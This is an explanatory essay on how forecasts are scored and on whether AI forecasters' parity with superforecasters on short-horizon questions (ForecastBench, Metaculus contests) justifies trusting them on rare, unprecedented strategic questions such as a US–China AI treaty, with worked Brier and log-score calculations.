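# Why short-horizon forecasting accuracy may not transfer to unprecedented strategic questions

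## How are forecasts scored, and what do leaders ask that is not scored?

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events, such as elections, wars or new laws, and later checking them against what happened. Researchers have run it as a competition between people for decades. Many of the competitors are now machine forecasters, which are AI systems, usually a language model with tools for searching the web and combining estimates. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed their results in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) and found the best people and the best machines "too close to clearly tell apart".

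He was judging mostly by questions that resolve within weeks or months. The people in governments and companies who are steering the arrival of advanced AI often need to know about the next few decades, about situations with no close parallel, and about what will happen if they themselves act one way or another. Whether a good record on the first kind of question justifies trust on the second depends first on what a forecasting record measures.

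### The Brier score

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 attached to an event that will or will not happen. One such forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Scoring therefore works over many forecasts, and the usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes/no question, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, define it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the mean over all N questions:

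Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score is their average, about 0.047. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because the error is always 0.5.

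Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. Reporting 90% worsens it to 0.25, and reporting 100% worsens it to 0.30. In general, someone who believes p and reports f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when she reports what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the honest report has a better expected score than any other report.

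Scoring a forecast by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 70%, but only 0.30 if she reports 100%. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, but only if she expects her forecast to be scored eventually.

### What goes into one number

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score by different routes. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review the standard way of splitting it:

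Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

If the event happens on 40 of 100 questions, someone who knows only that overall frequency and answers 40% every time scores 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. That score is the uncertainty part. No forecaster can change it, because it depends only on how often the event happens across the questions.

Now suppose a forecaster sorts the questions into two piles of 50, giving each event a 70% chance in the first pile and a 10% chance in the second. In the first pile 35 of the events happen, and in the second 5 do. Her calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is perfect, so miscalibration is 0. Her discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, is measured by how far each pile's frequency is from the overall 40%. Both piles are 0.3 away, which squares to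 0.09. Her score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15.

A second forecaster makes the same two piles but says 90% where the first said 70%. He discriminates between likely and unlikely events equally well, but his overconfidence adds a miscalibration penalty of 0.02, so he scores 0.17. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot supply missing discrimination. Anyone who has seen this forecaster's "90%" come true 70% of the time can read it as 70%, but this correction requires a record of past outcomes on similar questions.

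The split is easiest to interpret when every question concerns the same kind of event, such as rain tomorrow. Merkle and Hartman wrote their paper because forecasting competitions mix wars, elections, epidemics and stock prices, and an overall frequency of "the first listed option happened" means very little across that mix. Swapping the labels on some questions changes the calibration and discrimination figures, even though the forecasts are the same. They propose averaging over the possible labellings.

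The uncertainty term also explains why scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Suppose one forecaster answers 2% to every question about events that each happen 2% of the time. She shows no discrimination and scores about 0.02. Another forecasts matches between perfectly equal teams, knows everything that can be known about them, answers 50%, and scores 0.25. Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results in doubt, which brings real matches closer to this second case.

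Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparison of scores only when forecasters faced exactly the same situations, because otherwise the scores mix the predictability of the events with the skill of the forecaster. Meteorologists partly correct for this with a skill score, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. The first forecaster above improved on the reference score of 0.24 by 0.09, which gives a skill score of 0.375. (Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, though for the Brier score the problem fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.) The reference is usually a long-run frequency, such as the record of past temperatures in Seattle on the fourth of July, so even a skill score depends on a record of similar cases.

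### Tournaments, benchmarks and superforecasters

A forecasting tournament makes competitors' scores comparable by giving everyone the same questions. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the best-known one from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the top 2% superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, which is strong evidence that their success was not just luck. The term now covers anyone selected for a top tournament record.

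That tournament's organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so the record of the first superforecasters is mainly evidence about events in that range. They also used Brier's original scale, which adds up the squared errors on every option, so a 50% answer to a yes/no question scores 0.5. The best individual score in the second year, 0.14, was outstanding, though it looks mediocre beside the 0.047 in the worked example.

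ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI systems built by Karger and colleagues, releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. Nobody yet knows the answers, so they can't be in a model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates others from regularly updated datasets, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For each dataset question, a system gives separate forecasts for dates from seven days to ten years ahead, so the ten-year forecasts from the first round can't be scored until the mid-2030s. ForecastBench provisionally scores forecasts on open market questions by their squared distance from the latest crowd forecast, so until those questions resolve, the scores measure agreement with the crowd.

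A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning the answer. Short means under a year, medium one to ten years, and long more than ten. Organisers prefer short horizons because they need many answered questions to tell skill from luck. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, has about fifty questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections, and Alexander still thinks luck plays a large part in its rankings. An organiser could ask fifty twenty-year questions at once, but by the time the answers arrived, nobody would be using the system that made the forecasts.

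Scoring also needs criteria precise enough for strangers to agree on the answer. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025), a question about planned data centres, specifies which organisation's figures count, which chart settings to select and the approximate hour when the organisers will check. It also excludes sites outside the United States. Forecasters say that a question "resolves" when somebody can settle it by criteria like these, fixed in advance.

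### A question with a score and a question without one

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are also the subject of a typical tournament question: will a US state or an EU country restrict their development by September? Metaculus listed a version, "US/EU restriction on data center grid before Sep 2026?", among the related questions on its page for *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*. In June 2026 it stood at 30%, with 145 forecasters. In July, Ars Technica reported a one-year ban on data centre construction in New York (*New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry*, 2026). In August, the governor of Texas ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state had finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Whether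 either measure counts as a restriction depends on the question's detailed terms, but both were on public record before the deadline, and anyone can check them.

A head of government might ask whether the United States and China will sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by verifying what goes on in data centres, and whether to pursue such a treaty.

Alexander asked two machine forecasters about the first half. He specified cryptographic verification, meaning mathematical methods for checking a claim about a computation, and he reports no deadline. FutureSearch's system gave the treaty a 1% chance, and its competitor Preseen's system gave it 2.2%. He admits to an "uh oh" moment, because the movement he belongs to had just committed its money and energy to bringing about such a treaty. But he did not give up hope. He decided that the question was outside the range where these systems are probably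 good, and he recalled that AI experts had previously predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He also concedes that it is "a bad look" to reject the machines' forecasts the first time they conflict with his view of the world.

The figures have some support. In mid-September 2026, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quoted President Trump dismissing warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and an analyst who said that Beijing saw calls for a slowdown as a bid for American dominance. But the closeness of 1% and 2.2% doesn't show that they are accurate, because both systems may well build on similar language models and read the same web pages, so they could share an error. Someone with a stake in the treaty would discount the figures for the same reason Alexander does, though that doesn't make the reason wrong. The systems' Brier scores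 can't settle the disagreement, because they come from other questions.

More people will find themselves in his position now that forecasts are so cheap. A team of human superforecasters takes weeks to study a question and can cost tens of thousands of dollars. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040, he had an answer in five minutes for $8. Metaculus now offers a tool, Autocast, that forecasts any question a user types in. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the commentator Richard Hanania describes trying it on a war between the United States and China and on whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. It gave a percentage for both, just as it would for an election next month. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander says the field still has to find out how quickly AI's success declines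 on less traditional questions.

The treaty question differs from the September question in four ways that might matter: its time horizon, its lack of precedent, its dependence on what people do, and the possibility that it never resolves.

Metaculus asked whether the US would limit the computing capacity of individuals or companies before 2026, and that question resolved to No. A similar question with a 2050 deadline stood at 39.9%, and unless the US imposes such limits early, nobody will be able to score that forecast for decades. A treaty could take years to negotiate, and its effects would last even longer.

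A forecaster can also use past cases to estimate the answer to the September question. American states and European governments regularly regulate building and power supply, so the forecaster can collect similar cases (a reference class) and calculate how often the outcome occurred (the base rate). For the treaty, it is unclear which cases belong in the reference class. Nuclear arms control is the obvious candidate, but its inspectors count missiles, which are easier to count than computations.

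The outcome of the September question also depends on what people do, but hardly any of its forecasters can sway a state legislature. A leader who asks about the treaty will help decide whether it happens. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both governments push hard for the treaty, a 20% chance of success if they do, and no chance otherwise. The correct forecast is 1%. It is also 1% if both governments are certain to push hard but have a 1% chance of success. Pushing looks well worthwhile for a leader in the first case but probably not in the second, even though the forecast is the same. Events can also change the odds. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who consulted arms-control negotiators, expect no treaty if things go on as they are. But they told Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they expect Trump to take the matter directly to Xi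 after an AI incident that kills people.

Forecasters could score the first half of the leader's question, whether there will be a treaty, if someone set a deadline and wrote criteria for unclear cases, such as a deal between two presidents that the US Senate never ratified. No criteria can settle the second half, whether she should pursue the treaty. If she tries and fails, the attempt may still have been right, given a 20% chance of success and high enough stakes, and if she never tries, nobody finds out what trying would have achieved.

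## How accurate are machine forecasters on questions that resolve within months?

The best machine forecasters now score about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and from contests on Metaculus. ForecastBench has far more questions, but its superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. In the Metaculus contests, people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, but there are only about a hundred questions per season.

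### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that recalculates ForecastBench's scores from its public data and code, each round of the benchmark now has 500 questions, down from 1,000. Half are dataset questions, which software generates, and half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Ten days before forecasts are due, the organisers record each market question's price (or the crowd's forecast, on sites that don't use money), and entrants see this figure along with the question.

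Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. For market questions, the organisers correct for this on the main leaderboard by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the price is 70% on the day forecasts are due, a forecaster says 80%, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.09 and hers is 0.04, so her adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means she beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so the organisers estimate each question's difficulty from how forecasters in general did on it.

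The human scores come from a single round on 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each gave one set of forecasts. As a group, they clearly beat the best language model of the time. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, giving an adjusted score of −0.017. These 57 questions count for as much in the overall ranking as the 521 resolved dataset questions. A machine that enters in 2026 answers none of them. On market questions, the leaderboard therefore compares the machine's margin over today's market with the superforecasters' margin over the 2024 market.

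### The parity finding

The best-known claim that machines have caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. In July 2026 it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top machine entry came from Cassi AI, whose system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. A further model then turns these into a final probability.

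The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters differed in accuracy and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, also too high to rule out equal accuracy. But a high p-value is weak evidence that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can produce one even when their accuracy differs.

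Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no machine had done before. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas looking up figures and calculating base rates helps on dataset questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 machine entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new entries after about ten days.

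The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the statistical link between those questions and new ones weakens with time, and that the rankings could shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with a machine lead. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December.

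Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2026 that the general-purpose models ChatGPT and Claude trailed specialised forecasting systems by about six months.

### Is the human baseline fair?

The sharpest reply came from Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check. The company's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared machines that keep improving with human forecasts that were two years old. The superforecasters had hardly updated their forecasts and had worked largely alone, although Good Judgment Project research found that teams do better than individuals. The company says about eight people answered each question, while even its smallest commissions use 16 or more.

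The difficulty adjustment partly addresses this problem. Dominus checked whether the mix of questions in 2024 had made the superforecasters look better than they were, and found that correcting for it changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006. But the adjustment can't show how well a team of superforecasters would do with today's tools. It also assumes that the market is as accurate now as it was in 2024. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because machines now trade in the market, beating them by a given margin is harder today.

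The comparison may also favour the human forecasters. A reader commenting on an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, pointed out that the human score is for a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. A single language model doesn't benefit from this kind of aggregation, though Cassi's system does because it combines several models.

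Good Judgment also disputes that market questions test judgment about novel events. The institute's own examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and sports or climate databases help a great deal with both. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters of 2024 could not. It also gives a reason to be wary of the preliminary leaderboard, where four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters in March 2026 but three had dropped back by mid-April.

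The published scores are easy to misread. The leaderboard converts adjusted scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. On market questions, the superforecasters led by 80.3 to 75.8 in April and trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6 in August. Their adjusted score was the same both times. Their published score fell because the conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions, and these had become harder. The change in ranking is real, because the same conversion applies to every entrant on any given day.

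### How much of the score belongs to the market?

An entrant can do fairly well on market questions by copying the market price instead of forecasting. The ForecastBench team found that several language models did this. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

ForecastBench runs its own plain models, which lack the search tools of the specialised systems, with and without the market price. By Dominus's calculation, they typically score 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With it they score 68.1, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so on average their adjustments made the forecast worse.

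Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market price. He found that 442 did significantly worse and that none did demonstrably better after he corrected for running so many tests. Without that correction, some entries with no real edge would appear to beat the market by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came close, with adjusted scores of −0.022 (95% interval −0.040 to −0.006) and −0.017 (−0.035 to −0.002). Taken alone, each result would count as a significant win over the market. Dominus thinks it fair to read them that way, because other people had singled out both entries before he ran his tests. That reasoning is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it already led the leaderboard.

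Nobody has peer-reviewed this recalculation, and its headline is misleading. Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown in the prompt, but his test uses the price ten days later, when forecasts were due. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. Against the price in the prompt, fewer entries would fall short, and Cassi and the superforecasters would be further ahead. The broad finding still holds, because by a simpler count, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying the price in the prompt would have.

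Many of the questions also leave forecasters little room to improve on the market. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a price of 3% is right, even a forecaster who knew the outcome would improve on the market's expected score by only 0.03, compared with 0.25 at a price of 50%. The questions with extreme prices therefore mostly test whether entrants avoid large errors.

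A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still know something the market doesn't. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) tested for such knowledge across 25 ForecastBench rounds. They fitted a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then measured how much adding the forecaster's probability improved the fit. For language models, the improvement was equivalent to raising the probability of what happened by about 0.1%, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. For superforecasters, it was about 9%, but that figure comes from the one round from 2024. The paper is a preprint by developers of forecasting systems and has not been peer reviewed. Its result also applies mainly to plain models. Third-party systems that do their own research did slightly better, though the preprint treats that as a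 hypothesis to test.

Some entrants copy market prices, but Cassi may not, since its margin over the market would be hard to explain by copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of a machine forecaster on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The machine did no better than the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test covers little more than a dozen meetings, and it was a backtest, so the machine forecast events that had already happened.

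The value of a machine forecast to a leader depends on whether a prediction market covers the question. If one does, she can read the market price for free, so the forecast is worth paying for only to the extent that it differs from that price. Most of the questions she cares about have no market. On those, the machine has no price to copy, and a score it earned when it could see prices may overstate how well it will do.

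### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by having people and machines forecast alongside each other. Its benchmark, FutureEval, includes regular tournaments for automated forecasters, or bots. Metaculus also gives a sample of the questions to ten professionals ("Pros") chosen for their records on the site. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then takes the ten bots that do best on the remaining questions and compares their combined forecasts with those of the Pros.

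For a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability, p is the Pros' and ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 66%, the score is about −9.5. Zero means a tie, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
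| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives for the difference between the teams. In mid-2025, the bot team assigned roughly 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened. A year later the difference was well under 1%, though with so few questions a true gap of 6% in either direction remains plausible.

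The gap between bots and Pros narrowed faster than Metaculus expected. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that AI systems might overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027. The projection was based on major models running on a standard prompt, whereas the bot team consists of the best purpose-built systems. In its July reply, Good Judgment could still point to the Pros' large lead in these contests, because the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), did not come out until September.

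The bots tied with the Pros only as a carefully chosen team. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the result scored −12.1 against the Pros. Individual Pros took the top four places that season and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. The Cup's questions included the one about data-centre restrictions. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

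The win by such a cheap entry suggests either that good machine forecasting is now easy to build or that luck decided the order at the top, and one Cup isn't enough to tell which. The human entrants also may not be the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. The author still concludes that machines are now close to skilled human forecasters, but did not think so a year earlier.

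Some developers offer betting profits as evidence of accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times, one of the people behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% from June. Profits show that a forecaster beat the market price, which a Brier score doesn't show. But the public hears more about winners than losers, and a gain as large as the first requires repeatedly staking large sums, so it also reflects a willingness to risk losing everything.

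Earlier claims of parity with expert forecasters relied on backtests, which use questions that have already resolved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, described a system whose accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, with Brier scores of 0.108 and 0.111 respectively. However, the system's web searches could turn up the answers, and the developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test on 64 market questions, which they considered too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because nobody knew the answers when the bots made their forecasts.

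### Accuracy by subject

An average score also hides large differences between subjects. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 25 questions on each of six subjects, all from the first seven months of 2025. The models answered each question first from memory, then again with up to ten news extracts from before the question was created. The table shows the lowest and highest share of correct yes/no answers among the four models.

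| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84–88% | 76–84% |
| Politics | 64–72% | 64–72% |
| Technology | 64–72% | 48–68% |
| Entertainment | 52–68% | 40–56% |
| Sports | 48–60% | 56–64% |
| Finance | 40–56% | 52–68% |

With 25 questions per subject, a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the gap between geopolitics and finance is too large for that. The gap may reflect the kinds of questions asked rather than a better understanding of diplomacy than of markets. Geopolitics questions are often about whether something dramatic will happen soon, and a forecaster can do well on those by answering No every time. A finance question such as whether the S&P 500 will close above a level near its current one is close to a coin toss for anybody.

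News improved the models' forecasts in finance and mostly hurt them in entertainment and technology. One model correctly expected US tariffs on China to stay at or below 150% until the end of June 2025, then changed its answer after reading headlines about a likely rise. Another question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS for an academic programme and answered correctly, but with news it decided MATS stood for the Mid-America Trucking Show. These models date from 2025 and had no search tools of their own, so the best current systems may well avoid such mistakes.

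The paper's accuracy figures are more reliable than its Brier scores. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, yet the paper reports a Brier score of 0.40 for it. If the model had given each of its chosen answers a probability of at least 50%, its score could not have been worse than 0.34. The calculation probably sometimes treated the model's confidence in No as a probability of Yes.

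The accuracy of human crowds also varies by subject, which matters for machine forecasters that rely on crowd prices. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

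### A "strategic" test that resolves in weeks

One experiment seems to come closer to the questions that leaders ask. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a working draft led from the University of Michigan, tested whether language models could pick successful ventures from 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. GPT-5 summarized each project in about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the money raised so far.

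Nineteen models then compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which project would raise more money. Each model made 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined each project's rank. The researchers registered all the predictions in early November 2025, before the campaigns closed, so no model could have known the results.

They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one and about 0 when the two are unrelated. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put 79% of pairs in the right order. Three investors with MBA training ranked the same projects on camera, without digital help, and scored between 0.04 and 0.45. A ranking built from 346 managers' answers scored 0.19.

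The models' lead over people is less certain than it appears from these figures. With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Picking the best of 19 models after the results were known also favours the machines, because some of the winner's margin is probably luck. The managers' ranking also had little of a crowd's usual advantage of averaging out individual errors, because each manager made three comparisons and together they covered the 870 little more than once.

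Csaszar and colleagues call the skill strategic foresight because investors and managers also have to choose between ventures before they know the outcome. They acknowledge an opposing view that strategy depends on new theories about situations for which the relevant data don't yet exist. Their experiment can't settle that disagreement, because forecasters could draw on many similar Kickstarter campaigns and the backers did not react to the models' predictions. The results arrived within weeks and showed how much money each project raised, not whether the company later delivered its product or survived.

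## What does a good average score say about one rare, high-stakes question?

Even if a leader's question closely resembles the ones used to calculate a machine forecaster's Brier score, the forecaster could be wrong in a way that ruins her decision but barely affects the score. The score is an average over many questions, and she is asking only one. If her question is about a rare disaster, an error of two percentage points may matter more to her than an error of twenty points on an election.

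### The Brier score as an average over decisions

Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on a precaution that would prevent a $100 billion disaster. Her expected loss without it is the probability of the disaster times $100 billion, so the precaution is worth buying if that probability is above 1%. This threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

We call the threshold c and measure losses as a share of the loss from the disaster, so the precaution is a loss of c and the disaster is a loss of 1. A leader who takes the precaution whenever the forecast f is at least c can make two mistakes. If she takes it and there is no disaster, she loses c unnecessarily. If she skips it and the disaster happens, she loses 1 instead of c, which is 1 − c more than she had to lose.

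We can average the cost of these mistakes over every threshold from 0 to 1. She wastes money at every threshold up to f if there is no disaster, and is unprepared at every threshold above f if there is one.

No disaster: ∫₀^f c dc = f²/2

Disaster: ∫_f^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − f)²/2

These are half the squared errors that go into the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average loss from acting on the forecasts, with equal weight on every threshold. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) credits the general form of this result to the statistician Mark Schervish. His paper *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) describes a way to compare forecasters that covers every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions. He also warned that a good method for finding out who has forecast better so far may be a bad one for choosing whom to trust next.

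Equal weights make sense for an evaluator who doesn't know what decisions people will base on the forecasts. But they give thresholds below 2% only 2% of the total weight, and a leader guarding against a catastrophe will often have a threshold in that range. She also has just one threshold, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that a score based on a single threshold can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of it. If hers is 1%, she would act on a forecast of 2% or 40%, but not on one of 0.2%.

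### An error that barely affects the score

Suppose the true probability of the disaster is 2% and the forecaster says 0.2%. The leader skips the precaution, and her expected loss is $2 billion when it could have been $1 billion. The forecaster's expected Brier penalty, compared with reporting the true probability, is

(f − p)² = (0.002 − 0.02)² = 0.000324

Saying 51.8% when the true probability is 50% carries the same penalty. The penalty is so small because the error changes the decision only at thresholds between 0.2% and 2%, and makes no difference at the other 98.2% of thresholds. At a threshold c in that narrow range, the leader expects to lose p by doing nothing and c by acting, so the mistake raises her expected loss by p − c. Adding this up across the range gives (p − f)²/2, which is half the Brier penalty.

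In a tournament of 100 questions, one error like this adds about 0.000003 to the expected average score, far less than the effect of luck. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. A forecaster who knows all the true probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.1675 in these tournaments, but the actual score varies from one tournament to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.018.

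### How many questions would reveal the error?

A larger set of similar questions would reveal the error eventually. Suppose the forecaster says 0.2% on n independent questions, each about a disaster with a true probability of 2%, and a rival says 2% on all of them. On each question, the forecaster's squared error minus the rival's is

D = (f − o)² − (p − o)² = (p − f)(2o − p − f)

If there is no disaster, D is −0.0004, so the forecaster does slightly better than the rival. If there is a disaster, D is 0.0356, and the rival does much better. The average of D is (p − f)², or 0.000324. Its standard deviation is 2(p − f)√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.036 × 0.14, or 0.00504. Over n questions, the standard error of the average is 0.00504/√n. Setting the expected gap equal to two standard errors gives

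n = 16p(1 − p)/(p − f)² = 0.3136/0.000324 ≈ 970

With 970 questions, the observed gap would still be less than two standard errors about half the time. The test needs about 1,950 questions for an 80% chance of observing a gap of at least two standard errors. The superforecasters' ranking on ForecastBench is based on 578 resolved questions of all kinds.

If the forecaster gave 0.2% every time, counting the disasters takes fewer questions than comparing scores, because it tests only whether 0.2% is believable. If 0.2% is right, the expected number of disasters in 150 questions is 0.3, and the chance of seeing two or more is only 4%. If the true probability is 2%, that chance is 80%. This still takes 150 independent questions with similarly low forecasts. That is feasible for ordinary events, since about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices near 0% or 100%, but nobody has 150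 resolved questions about disasters costing $100 billion.

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but disasters often share causes. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis year, in which each disaster has an 11% chance, and the chance in other years is 1%. The average is still 2%, but outcomes within the same year now have a correlation of about 0.046. When every pair of questions has correlation ρ, n questions carry as much information as

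n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n gets, this can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 22 here. An organiser who needed the equivalent of 970 independent questions would have to run the test for about 45 years, no matter how many questions she asked each year.

### Would a logarithmic score do better?

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus uses a version of it to compare bots with its Pros. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain that the logarithmic score is also an average of decision losses, but with each threshold c weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and 101 at 1%.

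The expected logarithmic penalty for reporting f when the truth is p is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Under the logarithmic score, saying 0.2% when the true probability is 2% carries an expected penalty of about 0.028. That is 29% of the score a perfectly informed forecaster would expect, compared with 1.7% under the Brier score. It is also more than 40 times the logarithmic penalty for saying 51.8% when the true probability is 50%.

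But the logarithmic score reduces the number of questions needed only from about 970 to about 530. Although each disaster affects this score more, disasters are still just as rare, and only about eleven of the 530 questions would end in one.

The logarithmic score also has a drawback, which is that its penalties have no upper limit. A forecaster who says 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and no later success can make up for it. A forecast of 0.001% for an event that happens receives a penalty of 11.5, more than the combined penalties on 1,100 correct forecasts of 99%. One badly worded question can therefore decide a whole ranking. An organiser can prevent this by treating every forecast below, say, 0.1% as 0.1%, but the score then can't distinguish between forecasts below that level. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) accepts that a logarithmic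 score may be suitable for studying disasters, and describes it as "extremely punitive toward missing tiny-probability events".

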